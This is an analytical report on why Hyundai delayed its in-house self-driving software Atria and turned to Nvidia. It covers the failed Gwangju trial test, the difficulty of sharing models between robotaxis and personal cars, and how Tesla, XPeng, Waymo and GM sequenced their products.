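The newspaper attributes the Level 3 delays to technical limitations, but also calls legal liability a critical obstacle, since it is unclear who is at fault when a Level 3 car crashes. That problem is much smaller at Level 2. Hyundai could have dropped Level 3 and sold a hands-free Level 2 system instead, as General Motors and Ford did, but it had no such system ready.

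The late-2027 target for Level 2+ dates from March 2025, when Song Chang-hyeon presented it at a developer conference. Song had joined Hyundai when it bought 42dot in 2022, and at the time of the conference he ran both 42dot and Hyundai's Advanced Vehicle Platform division, which develops software and electronics for its cars. 42dot also announced that it was replacing its lidar-based approach with a camera-based one.

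Hyundai's own system was further from launch when the company announced the new date (34 to 40 months) than when Song set the original target about a year and a half earlier (up to 33 months). Some of the extra time may be for a harder task, since Hyundai called the 2027 system Level 2+, while the 2029 system is Level 2++ and has to drive in cities.

Song left abruptly in December 2025. Shortly afterwards, 42dot published its driving video of Atria, its first technical update since August 2023, according to The Korean Car Blog. Chung Euisun visited 42dot on 24 December, rode in an Ioniq 6 driven by Atria and reportedly praised the progress. Earlier that month he had said "we are still somewhat behind", but added that safety mattered more than closing the gap (The Korean Car Blog's *Hyundai Executive Chair Chung Euisun Reaffirms Autonomous Driving Strategy with 42dot Visit* (2025)).

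Park Min-woo, who had worked at Tesla and Nvidia, took over both of Song's jobs in January 2026. Song had focused on developing software in-house. Under Park, Hyundai expanded its partnership with Nvidia in March and presented the new roadmap in September.

The two-year delay applies to Hyundai's own software. Customers will get a hands-free Hyundai sooner because of Nvidia. The first Level 2+ cars are due in the first half of 2028, up to six months after Song's target.

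### Did Hyundai choose to wait?

Park told reporters in September that Hyundai could have launched Atria sooner if it had put everything into it. But he feared this would produce a half-baked Level 2++ system, far from what Hyundai ultimately wants. He said his biggest failure at Tesla and Nvidia had been exhausting his staff by rushing the immediate task. Choi said Nvidia's system will go on sale first so that 42dot can concentrate on Atria.

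Nobody outside Hyundai can check whether an all-out effort would have been faster. But if Hyundai could have met the old date only with a half-baked product, the project was behind. So even if Park is right, a Reuters report carried by KSL could also be right that the change of plan shows how hard Hyundai finds it to develop this software itself.

Park's account of the delay is self-serving. He inherited the 2027 target, so he takes little blame for missing it, and the new date gives him more than three years to deliver. But his admission that an earlier Atria might have been poor is more credible, because it is awkward for the head of 42dot to say so.

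He had also sounded less patient in June, when he said at a government technology fair that companies were now competing over how widely and quickly they could put their technology on the road, rather than to show off technical excellence (Seol). In September he predicted that cars without self-driving functions would become hard to sell, perhaps as early as 2027 or 2028. If he believes this, Hyundai had little choice but to buy Nvidia's system rather than wait for Atria with nothing else to sell.

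Hyundai was cautious before Park arrived. In October 2025 its chief executive, José Muñoz, said the company "should not bring to market a product that isn't perfect". Market insiders told Korea JoongAng Daily that Hyundai cites safety but is really reluctant to take risks with uncertain technology. Tesla instead gave unfinished features to selected drivers, collected data on the mistakes and corrected them in later updates. This exposes customers and other road users to the mistakes, but a company that waits for a perfect product gets no data from customers in the meantime.

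Reuters infers Hyundai's difficulties from the delay, the change of strategy and Song's exit. 42dot's history supports this. Hyundai had invested almost 2 trillion won (about $1.4 billion) in the company by October 2025, and 42dot had stopped several projects, including TAP!, its ride-hailing service for self-driving vehicles. The switch to cameras probably added to the delay, because developers had to retrain and retest the software to work without lidar.

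Choi Jun-won, a professor of AI at Seoul National University, said Hyundai appeared slow to respond to the industry's shift towards AI-centred driving. Han Ji-hyeong spent ten years in Hyundai's autonomous driving division before founding Autonomous A2Z, a start-up that now competes with Hyundai. He said carmakers in general had missed the right time to set their strategies.

### Two kinds of engineers

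Chung gave a different reason at the opening of an electric car plant in Ulsan on 3 December 2026, describing "bottlenecks when hardware and software engineers tried to collaborate". He said the two groups thought differently and that a traditional carmaker needed time to reconcile them.

This kind of friction could arise because engineers fix a car's wiring, computer and camera positions years before it goes on sale, while software developers may change their design every week. Suppliers need those years to build tools and test parts. If the developers decide they need another camera, engineers have to find room for it, run a cable and test the car again. If the hardware team moves a camera ten centimetres to suit a new windscreen, the network receives images from an angle it hasn't trained on.

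The group's structure gave its engineers many opportunities to disagree. A year before Chung's remarks, experts told Korea JoongAng Daily that overlapping responsibilities had held Hyundai back. Motional, 42dot and the Advanced Vehicle Platform division all worked on automated driving, while two more affiliates, Hyundai Mobis and Hyundai AutoEver, ran parallel projects. Song led two of these organisations at once, but that didn't solve the problem.

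Nvidia's schedule also supports Chung. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its city-driving software would reach American roads that year in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Hyundai signed up for Nvidia's technology in March but needs until the second half of 2028, 27 to 33 months later, to sell a car that uses it in cities. Carmakers normally need some of that time to prepare a new model. But Hyundai doesn't have to invent the driving software for these cars, so much of the work must be fitting it to the vehicle and testing the two together.

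Chung's admission is more credible because it is unflattering to Hyundai. But it is also convenient for him, since a clash of mindsets is nobody's fault in particular. As chair of the group, he shares responsibility for dividing the work among five organisations. He spoke of the friction in the past tense but gave no evidence that it is over.

### Strict rules and scarce data

South Korea is about two years behind China in autonomous driving, largely because of strict domestic rules and too little real driving data, according to Lee's *Hyundai's 2-track self-driving bid risks losing control of software future* (2026). The rules can add to the data shortage by limiting where test cars drive and what developers may do with the recordings. For example, South Korean developers have had to blur faces in street footage, which can hide whether a pedestrian has noticed the car. The country's test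 area is also one twenty-sixth the size of the one in Wuhan, China, according to Financial News' *South Korea's autonomous driving testbed is one-26th the size of Wuhan's* (2026).

The government puts less blame on the rules. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport's *Plan for Autonomous Driving Test Cities* (2026) notes that South Korea was the first country to set safety standards for Level 3, and attributes the country's weak position to a late response to the shift to AI. The ministry has an interest in defending its regulations, but Hyundai had a legal route to sell Level 3 cars at home and didn't use it.

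Korean rules explain even less about the American market, where they don't apply and where Hyundai could also have collected data.

The shortage of data is partly Hyundai's own doing. Hyundai and Kia sell millions of cars a year, many with lane-keeping and cruise control, but never set up those cars to send back driving data on the scale that Tesla did. TAP! added little, as its vehicles covered only 171,718 kilometres (107,000 miles) in about 28 months, roughly what 42dot's 40 collection cars could now drive in nine days. Because Hyundai was late to sell hands-free cars, it also had no customers generating data with them. The delay therefore caused some of the shortage, which in turn slows development of the next version.

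The accounts are mostly compatible. Hyundai started late on AI-based driving, spread the work across too many organisations, and changed its sensors in 2025 with too little data to train the new design quickly. The problem already existed when Park arrived, and he responded by deciding that a poor system in 2027 would be worse than a better one in 2029.

### The failed test in Gwangju

On 2 December 2026, the day Motional's driverless service opened in Las Vegas, Hyundai failed a state driving test in Gwangju, South Korea, and had to postpone its field demonstrations. The Korea Automobile Testing & Research Institute (KATRI) ran the test. Lee, who reported the failure, doesn't identify the car or the software, or say what Hyundai had to do to pass.

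The car was probably an Ioniq 5 running Atria. Hyundai agreed to supply about 200 cars for a government trial in Gwangju, each with eight cameras, one radar and possibly extra sensors. Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Kia to Launch Autonomous Driving Demonstration Project in Gwangju* reports that two start-ups, Autonomous A2Z and RideFlux, will run their own software on these cars, while Hyundai will use Atria. At 42dot in September, Choi saw the model intended for Gwangju, a robotaxi based on the Ioniq 5. 42dot planned to test an Atria-based Level 4 system in the trial.

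The test was most likely part of the safety check for a temporary permit, which a self-driving car needs before it can join the trial. The Korea Transportation Safety Authority, KATRI's parent body, set up a task force for these permits on 18 November and raised its safety verification staff from two to five (Ko, 2026, *Gwangju to launch real-road autonomous car trial*). South Korea's permit rules require, among other things, that a person can override the system at any time and that the car detects its own faults. Hyundai could have failed because the car drove badly or because a warning didn't work.

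The postponement seems to apply only to Hyundai's own demonstrations. The trial's first car had already begun driving in the Cheomdan district on 30 November, according to Newspim's *Gwangju 'Self-Driving Test City' Gets Under Way* (2026). The government wants 120 cars in the trial by the end of the year and 200 by January. By late November Hyundai and the two start-ups had received 105 cars for conversion and inspection.

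In October, *Gwangju Self-Driving Test City Half a Year Late* (Lee Seok-hoon, 2026) reported that Hyundai's late deliveries had already disrupted the project. The start-ups had to keep paying engineers and field staff who were waiting for cars. The agreement signed in May promised only a start in the second half of 2026, so the half-year delay in the title must refer to an earlier plan.

The failure in Gwangju suggests that Atria is well behind Motional's system at driving robotaxis. Cars in the trial will have safety drivers until at least mid-2027, so Hyundai apparently fell short of the standard for driving with a safety driver. On the day of the failure, Motional's cars were carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

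The comparison with Motional doesn't show how far behind Atria is. Motional has far more sensors on each car and years of practice in Las Vegas, where it never had to pass a comparable state driving test. Atria may need months of work before it can pass its test, or Hyundai may only have to fix a small fault and could pass within weeks.

The result is also weak evidence about the personal cars due in 2029, because those will always have a driver. But it is more independent than the September video, for which Hyundai chose the footage. There is also little reason to suspect that KATRI is hostile to Atria's design. In August, one of its researchers argued that South Korea had to move from hand-written rules to end-to-end driving to catch up with the leading countries, according to *200 Self-Driving Cars to Run in Gwangju* (Seol, 2026).

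Industry observers saw the trial as a test of 42dot's technical maturity and of whether it could catch up with Tesla, according to Asia Business Daily's *Autonomous Driving Demonstration in Gwangju Begins This Year*. Hyundai's delayed start postpones that test.

### Will Hyundai depend on Nvidia?

Chung says Hyundai can catch up with the leaders in two years, which would be the end of 2028. Atria isn't due until the second half of 2029, so if his forecast comes true, the personal cars that catch up will be using Nvidia's software.

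Critics doubt that Hyundai will catch up by 2029, because its rivals will also improve. An industry official told Lee that using Nvidia's platform was pragmatic, but that foreign competitors could make a bigger leap in the meantime. Hwang (2026) reports similar worries in *Six Months Under Park Min-woo*. Tesla and the Chinese carmakers BYD and XPeng already collect data from customers who use their systems, and in 2025 BYD announced that it would put driver assistance in all its cars, including the cheapest. The official also told Lee that Hyundai has one advantage, which is that its factories and worldwide sales network could bring its software to market quickly once the software is good enough.

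Hyundai may also find it hard to leave Nvidia. It will still need Nvidia's processors to train Atria, and the two companies work together on robots. Nvidia offers its driving technology to other carmakers too, which makes it harder for Hyundai to offer anything they can't. If Nvidia raises its prices or is slow to fix a fault, Hyundai will have little choice but to accept it until Atria is ready.

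Park replied that the partnership was "not about leaving our destiny entirely in their hands". He pointed to the joint design work and the data Atria will gain from it. Hyundai Motor and Kia's March announcement, *Hyundai Motor, Kia and NVIDIA Expand Strategic Partnership* (2026), describes the deal as a way to speed up development of Hyundai's own driving AI, alongside its existing work.

The plan is reasonable, and on paper Hyundai would rely solely on Nvidia for city driving for only about a year. But it will work only if the contract gives Hyundai broad rights to the data and the recordings suit Atria, and Hyundai hasn't disclosed those details. If the Nvidia-based cars have cameras in different positions, 42dot will have to adapt the images or collect more of its own. Hyundai seems aware of this problem, because it plans a "data union" in which different vehicles and organisations use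 a standard set of sensors and pool their data.

Atria also has to be good enough to replace a product that Nvidia will keep improving. If Nvidia's system is still clearly better in late 2029, Hyundai will have to decide whether to put Atria in its cars anyway or keep paying Nvidia.

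## Whether one system can serve both robotaxis and personal cars

Motional and 42dot belong to the same group, but each develops its own driving software. Jeon Byung-wook, a researcher at the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, thinks this is hard to avoid. He told The Korea Daily that a Level 4 car carries many sensors because nobody will intervene, and that developers build its AI model to match those sensors. He called the models for robotaxis and personal cars "fundamentally not shareable".

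To try to overcome this, Hyundai is standardising sensors across Hyundai, Kia, 42dot and Motional around Nvidia's Drive Hyperion 10, according to Lee. It also plans to pool the data and eventually extend Atria, its software for personal cars, to Level 4. If the plan works, data from Motional's driving in Las Vegas could help improve the personal cars; otherwise, Hyundai will have to keep paying for two systems.

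### Why a model depends on its sensors

Hyundai's cars are still a long way from having common sensors.

| Car or design | Cameras | Radars | Lidars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atria test car | 8 | 1 | None |
| Hyundai's data-collection car | Up to 12 | Up to 5 | 1 |
| Nvidia's full Hyperion 10 set | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| Motional's robotaxi | 13 | 11 | 5 |

The difference matters most for distance. A camera system can estimate how far away a cyclist is from the cyclist's height in the image:

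Distance = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ height in the image in pixels

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a cyclist 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away is 51 pixels high. If the software measures 49 pixels, it puts the cyclist 1.6 metres too far away. At 80 metres, the same two-pixel mistake puts the cyclist nearly seven metres too far away. A lidar would typically be wrong by a few centimetres at either distance.

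Real networks estimate distance better than this formula because they also use the road surface, movement and several cameras. But a planner trained on lidar distances may leave only a small margin for error. If engineers gave it camera estimates instead, it might pull out too close in front of the cyclist. Atria, by contrast, could run on a robotaxi's cameras, but it would not use the five lidars until 42dot changed the network and retrained it.

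Developers can reduce this dependence by switching off sensors at random during training, so that the network learns to drive with the remaining ones. They can also convert all sensor data into a common overhead map of the scene, which the same planner can use in every car. The planner still needs retesting, because a map made from eight cameras contains different errors from one made with five lidars.

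### What can move from one car to the other

Scenes recorded by robotaxis transfer well to personal cars. If a taxi cuts in front of a Motional robotaxi at a casino entrance, 42dot could use the robotaxi's lidar measurements to train Atria, as it can with measurements from its own collection cars. It could also rebuild the scene in simulation as Atria's eight cameras would have recorded it.

Test methods transfer too. Once engineers have identified a useful test situation, such as a taxi cutting in from the right at 15 miles an hour, they can use it for any car. The pass mark may differ, because a supervised car has a driver who might brake.

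Developers can start with a pretrained network that has already learned how trucks turn and pedestrians hesitate, then adjust it for another car with a smaller amount of that car's own data. They can also use distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the output of a large one. The Chinese carmaker XPeng is using distillation to bring its newest driving model to older cars with two Nvidia Orin-X chips, which together have roughly a sixth of the computing power of its robotaxi.

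Computers are probably the easiest part to share. Nvidia offers Hyperion for passenger cars, robotaxis and delivery fleets, according to WardsAuto. A robotaxi needs more backup systems than a supervised car, but both can use the same chips and development tools.

Safety arguments are much harder to transfer from robotaxis to personal cars. Motional's safety case covers a particular car in a particular environment. The claim that the car stays safe after a front camera fails may depend on lidars that a personal car doesn't have. Hyundai could reuse the structure of the argument and the list of hazards, but it would need new evidence for most of the claims.

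Atria drives with ordinary navigation maps, so Motional's detailed maps are of little direct use to it, but they could still help with training. If a map records where each lane leads at a junction in Las Vegas, 42dot can check whether Atria works out the same thing from camera images.

Jeon is therefore right about finished models but probably too pessimistic about the work behind them. Much of the cost of automated driving goes into finding difficult scenes and testing the software on them, and different cars can share that work.

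### What Hyundai has shared so far

The group's two programmes most visibly share a car, the Ioniq 5, which serves as Motional's robotaxi, 42dot's data-collection car and the model for the Gwangju trial. But this is little evidence that they share software, because Waymo also uses the Ioniq 5 and fits it with its own driving system, according to *Waymo and Toyota Announce Robotaxi Partnership* (Herger, 2026).

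In January 2026, software sharing was still at an early stage. *Hyundai Motor Company pushes ahead on autonomous driving* (Kim, 2026) reports that Yoo Ji-han, then head of Hyundai and Kia's autonomous driving development centre, said the group was looking at ways to share data and integrate models between Motional and 42dot. Hyundai was also considering how to combine Motional's safety testing with 42dot's plans. Motional planned to train models on data from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston and merge them into its Large Driving Model.

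In March, Hyundai Motor and Kia announced a single architecture for Level 2 to Level 4 and one training pipeline for all the group's data. WardsAuto reported that Nvidia's Hyperion would also go into Motional's robotaxis, but in their announcement the companies committed Motional only to further discussions with Nvidia.

By September Hyundai had begun standardising its sensors. Kwon Jeong-hyun, Yoo's successor, said the planned "data union" would extend beyond the group's own vehicles, Choi reports. Hyundai hasn't said how much of Motional's data 42dot has used, or whether either company's models run in the other's cars.

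The Gwangju trial suggests that Hyundai's robotaxis and personal cars don't share much yet. Hyundai had Motional's Level 4 system close to launch in Las Vegas, but Choi reports that it chose Atria for the Level 4 trial in Korea. Motional's system would have needed training on Korean roads. Even so, Hyundai now has two Level 4 programmes with different sensors and software.

Shared sensors would also have drawbacks for Motional. If it adopted the full Hyperion 10 set, its car would lose four lidars and two radars and gain one camera. Motional would have to retrain its models and redo parts of its safety case. Switching with the next vehicle would make more sense, since Motional already expects to develop that one with Hyundai.

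Even then, the robotaxi and the personal car wouldn't be identical. Hyundai's first Nvidia-based cars will have no lidar and apparently only one radar. Standardising the cameras may be most useful, because if every car has the same lenses in the same positions, a recording from one can train software for all of them.

### Tesla and XPeng sold personal cars first

Other companies have already tried several of the routes open to Hyundai.

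| Company | Supervised city driving in personal cars | Passenger rides with nobody at the wheel | Same basic design for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Since 2020 | Since 2026, in eight cities | Yes |
| XPeng | Since 2022 | Trial rides in 2026 | Yes |
| Waymo | None | Since 2020, now in 15 cities | No personal car yet |
| GM | None | 2022 to 2023, through Cruise | No |
| Hyundai | Planned for 2028 | Since December 2026, in one city | No |

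Tesla is the clearest exception to Jeon's rule. It uses the same cameras, computers and AI in its personal cars and its robotaxis, which have no lidar. Tesla gave selected customers supervised city driving in October 2020 and gradually extended it to all buyers who paid for it.

The robotaxi took far longer. In 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began rides in June 2025, with 10 to 12 Model Y cars and a supervisor in each. According to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026), the Austin fleet did not appear to be running fully without supervisors until August 2026. That was nearly six years after the first customers got city driving.

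Tesla's reported unsupervised mileage then grew quickly, from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By early December its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, but Tesla didn't say whether that includes supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). If all of them were unsupervised, Tesla must have averaged about 700,000 miles a week since September. Its best week up to mid-October was 558,000 miles, so that average is possible only if the service kept growing quickly.

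Kothari, citing a crowd-sourced tracker, puts Tesla's robotaxi fleet at more than 1,300 cars. The fleet includes the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, which carries passengers in Austin and Dallas and is due in Miami on 10 December. TechSpot lists driverless Model Y rides in five Texas cities and three in Florida. Both states restrict driverless cars less than most, so where the service operates depends on the law as well as the software.

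Tesla has not let owners of ordinary cars stop supervising the driving, even though their cars share the robotaxi's basic design. In October it said private customers might receive Cybercabs by the end of 2026. Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that those customers wouldn't be able to use them. A robotaxi company chooses the streets, maintains the cars and has staff to help when one gets stuck. A private car running the same software might be anywhere, with a dirty camera and nobody nearby to help.

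XPeng has followed Tesla in launching supervised driving before a robotaxi, and in many design choices. It launched supervised city driving in its home city of Guangzhou in 2022. Its robotaxi, YOYO, is based on the GX, an SUV it sells to the public. It has four of XPeng's own Turing chips and runs the company's second-generation vision-language-action model (Monika (2026), in *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*). It relies on cameras, without lidar or detailed maps, according to Schock (2026), in *Xpeng Yoyo*, an AI-assisted German report based on Chinese coverage.

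XPeng received approval for a citywide Level 4 trial in October 2026, 11 months after announcing its robotaxi business. By August its cars had completed more than 2,000 internal test trips. Passengers need an invitation code, so the service is still small.

ifanr's *Robotaxis About to Begin Driverless Operation* (2026), a Chinese report on XPeng's November technology event, reports that passengers have begun riding with nobody in the driver's seat. XPeng plans a demonstration service of this kind in some areas by the end of the year. The Chinese term leaves open whether a safety officer sits elsewhere in the car. In August, XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, gave 2027 as the target for passenger service without safety officers, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Robotaxi completes over 2,000 internal tests in Guangzhou* (2026).

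XPeng's 11 months followed years of developing city driving for its customers, so they are not directly comparable with Motional's six years. Getting a trial permit is also much easier than launching an open service. XPeng is well ahead of Hyundai in personal cars but still slightly behind Motional in driverless rides.

### Waymo and GM began with robotaxis

Waymo grew out of a Google project that once considered a product for personal cars. In 2013 Google let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on highways while the employees supervised. Cameras filmed them using their phones, putting on make-up and napping. Google dropped that product and concentrated on cars that need no driver.

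Waymo planned to open a driverless public service in 2018 but did not do so until October 2020, in the Phoenix area. It now operates in 15 US cities. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, seven times as many as Tesla drove in its best week. Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by the end of June.

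Tesla beat Waymo's latest published mileage in one city, Austin. It drove 438,000 miles there without a supervisor in the week to 18 October, and Musk said the race there "was never a real contest". Waymo's figure of 406,000 was a weekly average for April to June, since it publishes its mileage about three months late. Waymo may have grown in Austin since then.

Waymo has moved its driving system between different cars fairly easily. Herger lists the Jaguar I-Pace, the Zeekr-built Ojai, the Ioniq 5 and now Toyota's bZ4X. Waymo brings its own sensors and computers to each car, so it can keep most of the driving model's inputs similar. This supports Jeon's view that the sensor set matters more than the car.

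Moving into personal cars has been much slower. Waymo and Toyota signed a preliminary agreement in April 2025 that included personal cars, but eighteen months later they announced firm plans only for robotaxis. Toyota will build the bZ4X with Waymo's equipment at its Takaoka plant, and the two companies will start testing a fleet in Japan in 2027, with the United Kingdom and other markets to follow. Toyota (2026) says they will "continue to explore" the technology for personally owned Toyotas.

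Waymo would have to make its equipment cheaper and decide what happens when an owner leaves the area it has mapped. One solution is a car that drives itself without supervision inside that area and that its owner drives everywhere else. This would avoid the attention problem that worried Google in 2013, but people who live outside the area would have little reason to buy it.

General Motors is the closest parallel to Hyundai, because it also had a driverless robotaxi before its customers could buy supervised city driving. GM has sold Super Cruise, a hands-free highway system, since 2017, while its subsidiary Cruise developed robotaxis separately. In 2022 Cruise began carrying the public in driverless cars in San Francisco. GM also planned Ultra Cruise, a hands-free system for city streets, but cancelled it before releasing it.

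GM closed Cruise in December 2024 and turned to automating personal cars. In October 2025 it said its new system would use Cruise's simulation tools and AI models trained on five million driverless miles. These are the parts that should transfer between robotaxis and personal cars.

GM's new system is due in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV, and will let the driver look away from the road on highways. In October 2026 GM said it would also offer the system on pickups and other large SUVs, but gave no date, according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026). GM has begun testing pre-production vehicles on a track, according to EconoTimes' *GM Plans Eyes-Off Driving* (2026).

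Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, expects this route to lead back to robotaxis. "Ultimately, the two converge," he said, because GM will expand the set of roads its personal cars can handle until they can drive wherever a robotaxi can (Popa (2026), in *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*). GM also hopes its customers' cars will one day run errands by themselves, according to Chilton (2026), in *Forget DoorDash, GM Wants Your Next Car To Run Errands For You*. GM currently has no driverless service and no date for expanding beyond highways.

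### Which product is easier to introduce?

Tesla and XPeng both sold supervised city driving years before they had robotaxis, which suggests that Level 4 in a limited area isn't always easier to introduce than Level 2++. Tesla is the stronger evidence because it wanted robotaxis by 2020 and couldn't deliver them, while its customers were already using much the same technology under supervision. Many Chinese carmakers also sell Level 2++ without running robotaxis, but they are weaker evidence because most of them never tried to launch a robotaxi.

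A higher level of automation can also come first. GM and Hyundai both had driverless cars on public roads before they could sell supervised city driving, so the level alone doesn't determine the order.

Part of the explanation is that "introduced" means different things for the two products. Tesla could release city driving in 2020, long before its software was ready to drive alone, because its customers were behind the wheel to correct its mistakes.

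How each company organised its work seems to predict the order better. Tesla and XPeng developed automated driving for the cars they were selling, with sensors cheap enough for those cars. GM and Hyundai put their Level 4 work into separate companies, which chose sensors and software for a robotaxi. Their other divisions developed driver assistance, often with outside suppliers. Car executives and analysts told Reuters that traditional carmakers have struggled with software partly because they tend to outsource it, according to Claims Journal.

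Five companies are too few to prove the point, and Tesla and XPeng are also younger than the traditional carmakers, build mainly electric cars and were quicker to send software updates to customers. But the comparison helps separate general causes from those specific to Hyundai.

Some causes apply to every company:

- A supervising driver lets a carmaker sell software that isn't ready to drive alone.
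- A limited area makes driverless operation easier. Even Tesla, whose personal cars drive almost anywhere under supervision, runs its robotaxis only in chosen cities.
- A driverless service needs its own proof of safety, even when it shares software with a personal car.

Together, these conditions explain how Motional could launch without waiting for Hyundai's personal cars, but not why Hyundai had no Level 2++ car to sell in the meantime. Tesla, XPeng and several other Chinese companies had one under the same conditions.

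The price of lidar doesn't explain Hyundai's delay with personal cars either, since Tesla and XPeng sell city-driving features without lidar. Unlike them, Hyundai shifted to AI-based driving late, divided the work among five organisations and lacks driving data from customers. GM's cancellation of Ultra Cruise suggests that Hyundai isn't the only traditional carmaker with such problems.

### What each order gains and risks

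Starting with personal cars produces a lot of data. XPeng delivered 103,295 cars in the second quarter of 2026. In the first month after it released its second-generation driving model, drivers used the system for more than half of their miles, according to ifanr. If all the cars from that quarter had the system and each covered 8,000 miles a year, they would produce about 400 million assisted miles annually at that rate of use, compared with about 200 million miles for Waymo at its recent pace.

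But developers learn less from a supervised mile about how the car would cope alone. Waymo and Motional learn what happens when nobody corrects the car, including how it gets stuck and how other drivers react to it. Tesla had billions of supervised miles and still needed more than a year of robotaxi rides before it removed the supervisors from its Austin fleet.

Personal cars also bring in money sooner. If Waymo earned an average of $2 per driverless mile, including miles without a passenger, its revenue would be about $400 million a year. A carmaker could earn the same from 340,000 subscribers at $99 a month, and those customers would pay for their own cars, electricity and cleaning. XPeng will start charging new buyers a subscription in the second quarter of 2027. GM has a similar interest because carmakers average around 10% profit on vehicles and can make 30% to 40% on software services,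 according to figures from the consultancy PwC in Claims Journal.

A robotaxi can bring in far more money than a personal car. At $2 a mile, one that drives 150 miles a day takes in about $110,000 a year. It also costs far more to run, and its owner has to pay those costs even when demand is weak. XPeng wants to avoid much of that expense by selling cars and technology to local partners, who would run the services and share the revenue.

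The safety risks also differ. A robotaxi company can begin with a few cars and stop all of them within minutes if it discovers a fault. But it has no driver to share the blame with, and one badly handled crash put Cruise on the way to closure. A carmaker that starts with supervised driving exposes many more people to early mistakes, in places it doesn't control. Later, it may be tempted to remove the supervision from a very large fleet with a single software update, which would expose every car to a rare fault at once.

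Personal cars have a clear advantage in geographic reach. XPeng has tested one driving model in China, Germany, the Netherlands and France, and aims to deliver cars with city driving in Europe in the first half of 2027. It didn't need a depot or remote staff in each city first. Waymo took six years to expand from one metropolitan area to 15 cities, although it is now adding cities faster.

Hyundai has dealers in most of the world, so it stands to gain more from this advantage than XPeng does. Until 2028, however, those dealers will have no city-driving system to sell, and Motional will gain driverless experience mainly in Las Vegas.
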